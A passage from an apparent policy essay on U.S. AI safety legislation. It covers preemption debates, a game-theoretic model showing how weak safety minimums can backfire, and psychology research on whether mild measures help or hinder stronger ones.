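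Trahan has since proposed changing the trade. Her November summary calls for "floor preemption," under which state laws that protect people more than the federal one would survive. Lawmakers would still have to specify who makes that comparison. A state might require faster incident reports than Congress but set lower fines, and it isn't obvious which law would be more protective. Her updated version would also require developers to report near misses and give outside evaluators a place inside the largest companies.

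Trahan writes that strong safety and transparency rules once seemed the best anyone could hope for and are now "table stakes." This supports the sequencing view, although she has an interest in presenting her bill as the natural next step. The federal bill is evidence that state laws changed what legislators propose, perhaps because companies facing several state laws have more reason to want one national law. It does not yet show that state laws affect what legislators enact. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but President Trump could veto whatever they pass.

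### How a weak rule can lower safety

A modest law can also do harm without affecting any later law, if companies respond by doing less safety work. In the multitask model, a company may move effort from safety to labels. Laufer and colleagues study a case in which a developer leaves safety work to the companies that adapt its model.

In their game, the regulator moves first and sets a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist adapting the developer's model, or both. The two companies then agree how to split the revenue. The developer decides how safe to make the model, and the specialist, seeing the result, decides how much safety to add. If either company walks away, neither earns anything.

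Let *D* be the level of safety the developer reaches, *F* the final level, and *s* the developer's share of the revenue. With the paper's simplest settings, multiplied by 100 to avoid decimals, the profits are:

developer's profit = *sF* − *D*²/100

specialist's profit = (1 − *s*)*F* − (*F* − *D*)²/100

Each unit of safety brings in $1, but each unit a company adds costs it more than the one before. If the two companies split the revenue equally, each adds safety until another unit would cost it 50 cents, which happens at 25 units. Without any law, the product therefore reaches 50 units of safety.

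If the law requires only that the specialist's product reach a safety level of 40, the rule backfires, as in the earlier example. The developer adds no safety and earns $20 instead of $18.75. The specialist adds all 40 units because it still makes $4 by doing so, and safety falls from 50 to 40.

| Minimum set by law | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
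|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | $18.75 | $18.75 |
| 40 for the specialist | 0 | 40 | 40 | $20 | $4 |
| 100 for the specialist | 29 | 71 | 100 | $41 | $0 |
| 50 for the developer | 50 | 25 | 75 | $12.50 | $31.25 |
| 50 for the developer, 100 for the specialist | 50 | 50 | 100 | $25 | $25 |

A very weak rule would change nothing. If the minimum were 30, the developer would earn only $15 by doing nothing, so it would carry on as before. With an equal split, the rule backfires only when the minimum lies between 37.5 and 50, so it can't reduce safety by more than a quarter. A strict rule on the specialist alone raises safety, but the developer does just enough to stop the specialist from leaving and takes all the profit.

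A law that covers both companies works best. In the last row, the product is twice as safe as it would be without a law, and each company earns a third more. The companies can't reach this result by themselves, because if the developer added 50 units and trusted the specialist to do the same, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 25, leaving the developer with $12.50. The law gives each company a reason to rely on the other, so both might want it.

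The model describes companies that are partners, so it doesn't clearly explain why rivals like OpenAI and Anthropic supported Illinois's audits. A developer that wants its competitors to take the same precautions faces a different problem from the one in the model.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on the specialist will backfire however the two companies split the revenue, as long as each gets a share, though the size of the effect varies a lot. In my simplified settings above, the developer's share was fixed before the law came in.

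When the companies instead bargain after the regulator announces a minimum of 49, and choose the split that gives them the most money in total, the developer takes about 88 percent of the revenue and does half the work. Safety then falls only from 50 to 49. The effect is also small when the developer's share is small. If the developer keeps a tenth of the revenue, a weak rule can lower safety by at most 5 percent.

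The result holds in some more complicated versions of the model. In one example with three specialists, a safety minimum that applied only to them made two of the three products less safe. Laufer and colleagues also solved nearly 50,000 versions in which the companies could invest in performance as well as safety, and found both rules that backfired and rules that left everyone better off.

Other assumptions matter more:

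- **Either company can supply the same safety.** A hospital can add checks to a diagnostic tool, but it can't easily remove a model's knowledge of how to make a pathogen. If the specialist can't do the developer's part, the developer can't leave it to the specialist.
- **Safer products earn more.** Without this, neither company would invest in safety unless the law required it, so there would be nothing for a weak rule to reduce.
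- **The regulator can measure safety and companies always comply.** For catastrophic risk, no regulator can yet do this.
- **The specialist would rather do extra work than leave.** A specialist with several developers to choose from could demand a safer model.

The model is therefore a poor argument against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, which bind developers and mainly require disclosure instead of setting a minimum level of safety. It is more relevant to federal pre-emption of state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let states keep regulating the companies that deploy AI while limiting what they could require of developers. The bill also put federal duties on developers, so both groups would have had rules, at least for catastrophic risk. A federal law that stopped states from regulating developers without regulating them itself would come much closer to the case in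 which weak rules backfire.

### What people do when offered a mild measure

Psychologists and economists have tested whether accepting something small makes people more or less willing to accept something large, and have found evidence of both effects.

*Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) reports six experiments on climate policy. Fewer people supported a carbon tax when they could also choose a milder measure, a plan to enroll households in green energy automatically unless they opted out. The effect appeared even in an experiment with people involved in policymaking. The researchers think the plan gave people false hope of solving the problem without much cost. Support for the tax no longer fell when the researchers told people how little the plan would achieve and made the tax seem less costly.

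New York's negotiations over the RAISE Act resembled this experiment, because both a strict version and a milder one were available. But Hochul and the lawmakers also had to deal with lobbyists, a threatened veto and California's example, none of which the participants faced. The experiments also measured support at only one moment, so they can't show whether a legislature that chooses the mild measure this year will be less willing to pass the strict one in three years, when it may have seen how little the mild one achieved. They do suggest that, as a simple precaution, supporters of a modest bill should say plainly what it won't prevent.

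The opposite idea is the foot-in-the-door effect, in which agreeing to a small request makes a person more likely to agree to a larger one. In the best-known experiment, from 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly sign about safe driving on their lawns. About 17 percent of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76 percent of those who had already accepted a small sign about safe driving. One explanation is that people who help once start to see themselves as helpful.

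Later experiments found weaker effects. *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (Beaman et al., 1983) combined the results of many of them and found a small effect on average. In some experiments, the small request made people less willing to agree to the large one.

Even a large effect might not carry over to legislatures. In the experiments, the same person received both requests, usually for personal favors, whereas a legislature's membership changes at elections and its laws mostly impose burdens on other people. The effect also can't explain how frontier laws spread from state to state, because Illinois's legislators had never voted for California's. It could apply to a governor or legislator who supports one AI law and then considers a stronger one, as Hochul may soon do in New York.

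Small effects could still matter a lot if the stronger law is much more valuable. Suppose a modest law is worth 1 and a strong one would be worth another 20. Passing the modest law is a mistake if it lowers the chance of the strong one by more than 5 percentage points, since 0.05 × 20 = 1. If it raises that chance by 5 points, the modest law's total value doubles to 2. Legislatures can't tell from either set of experiments which effect to expect.
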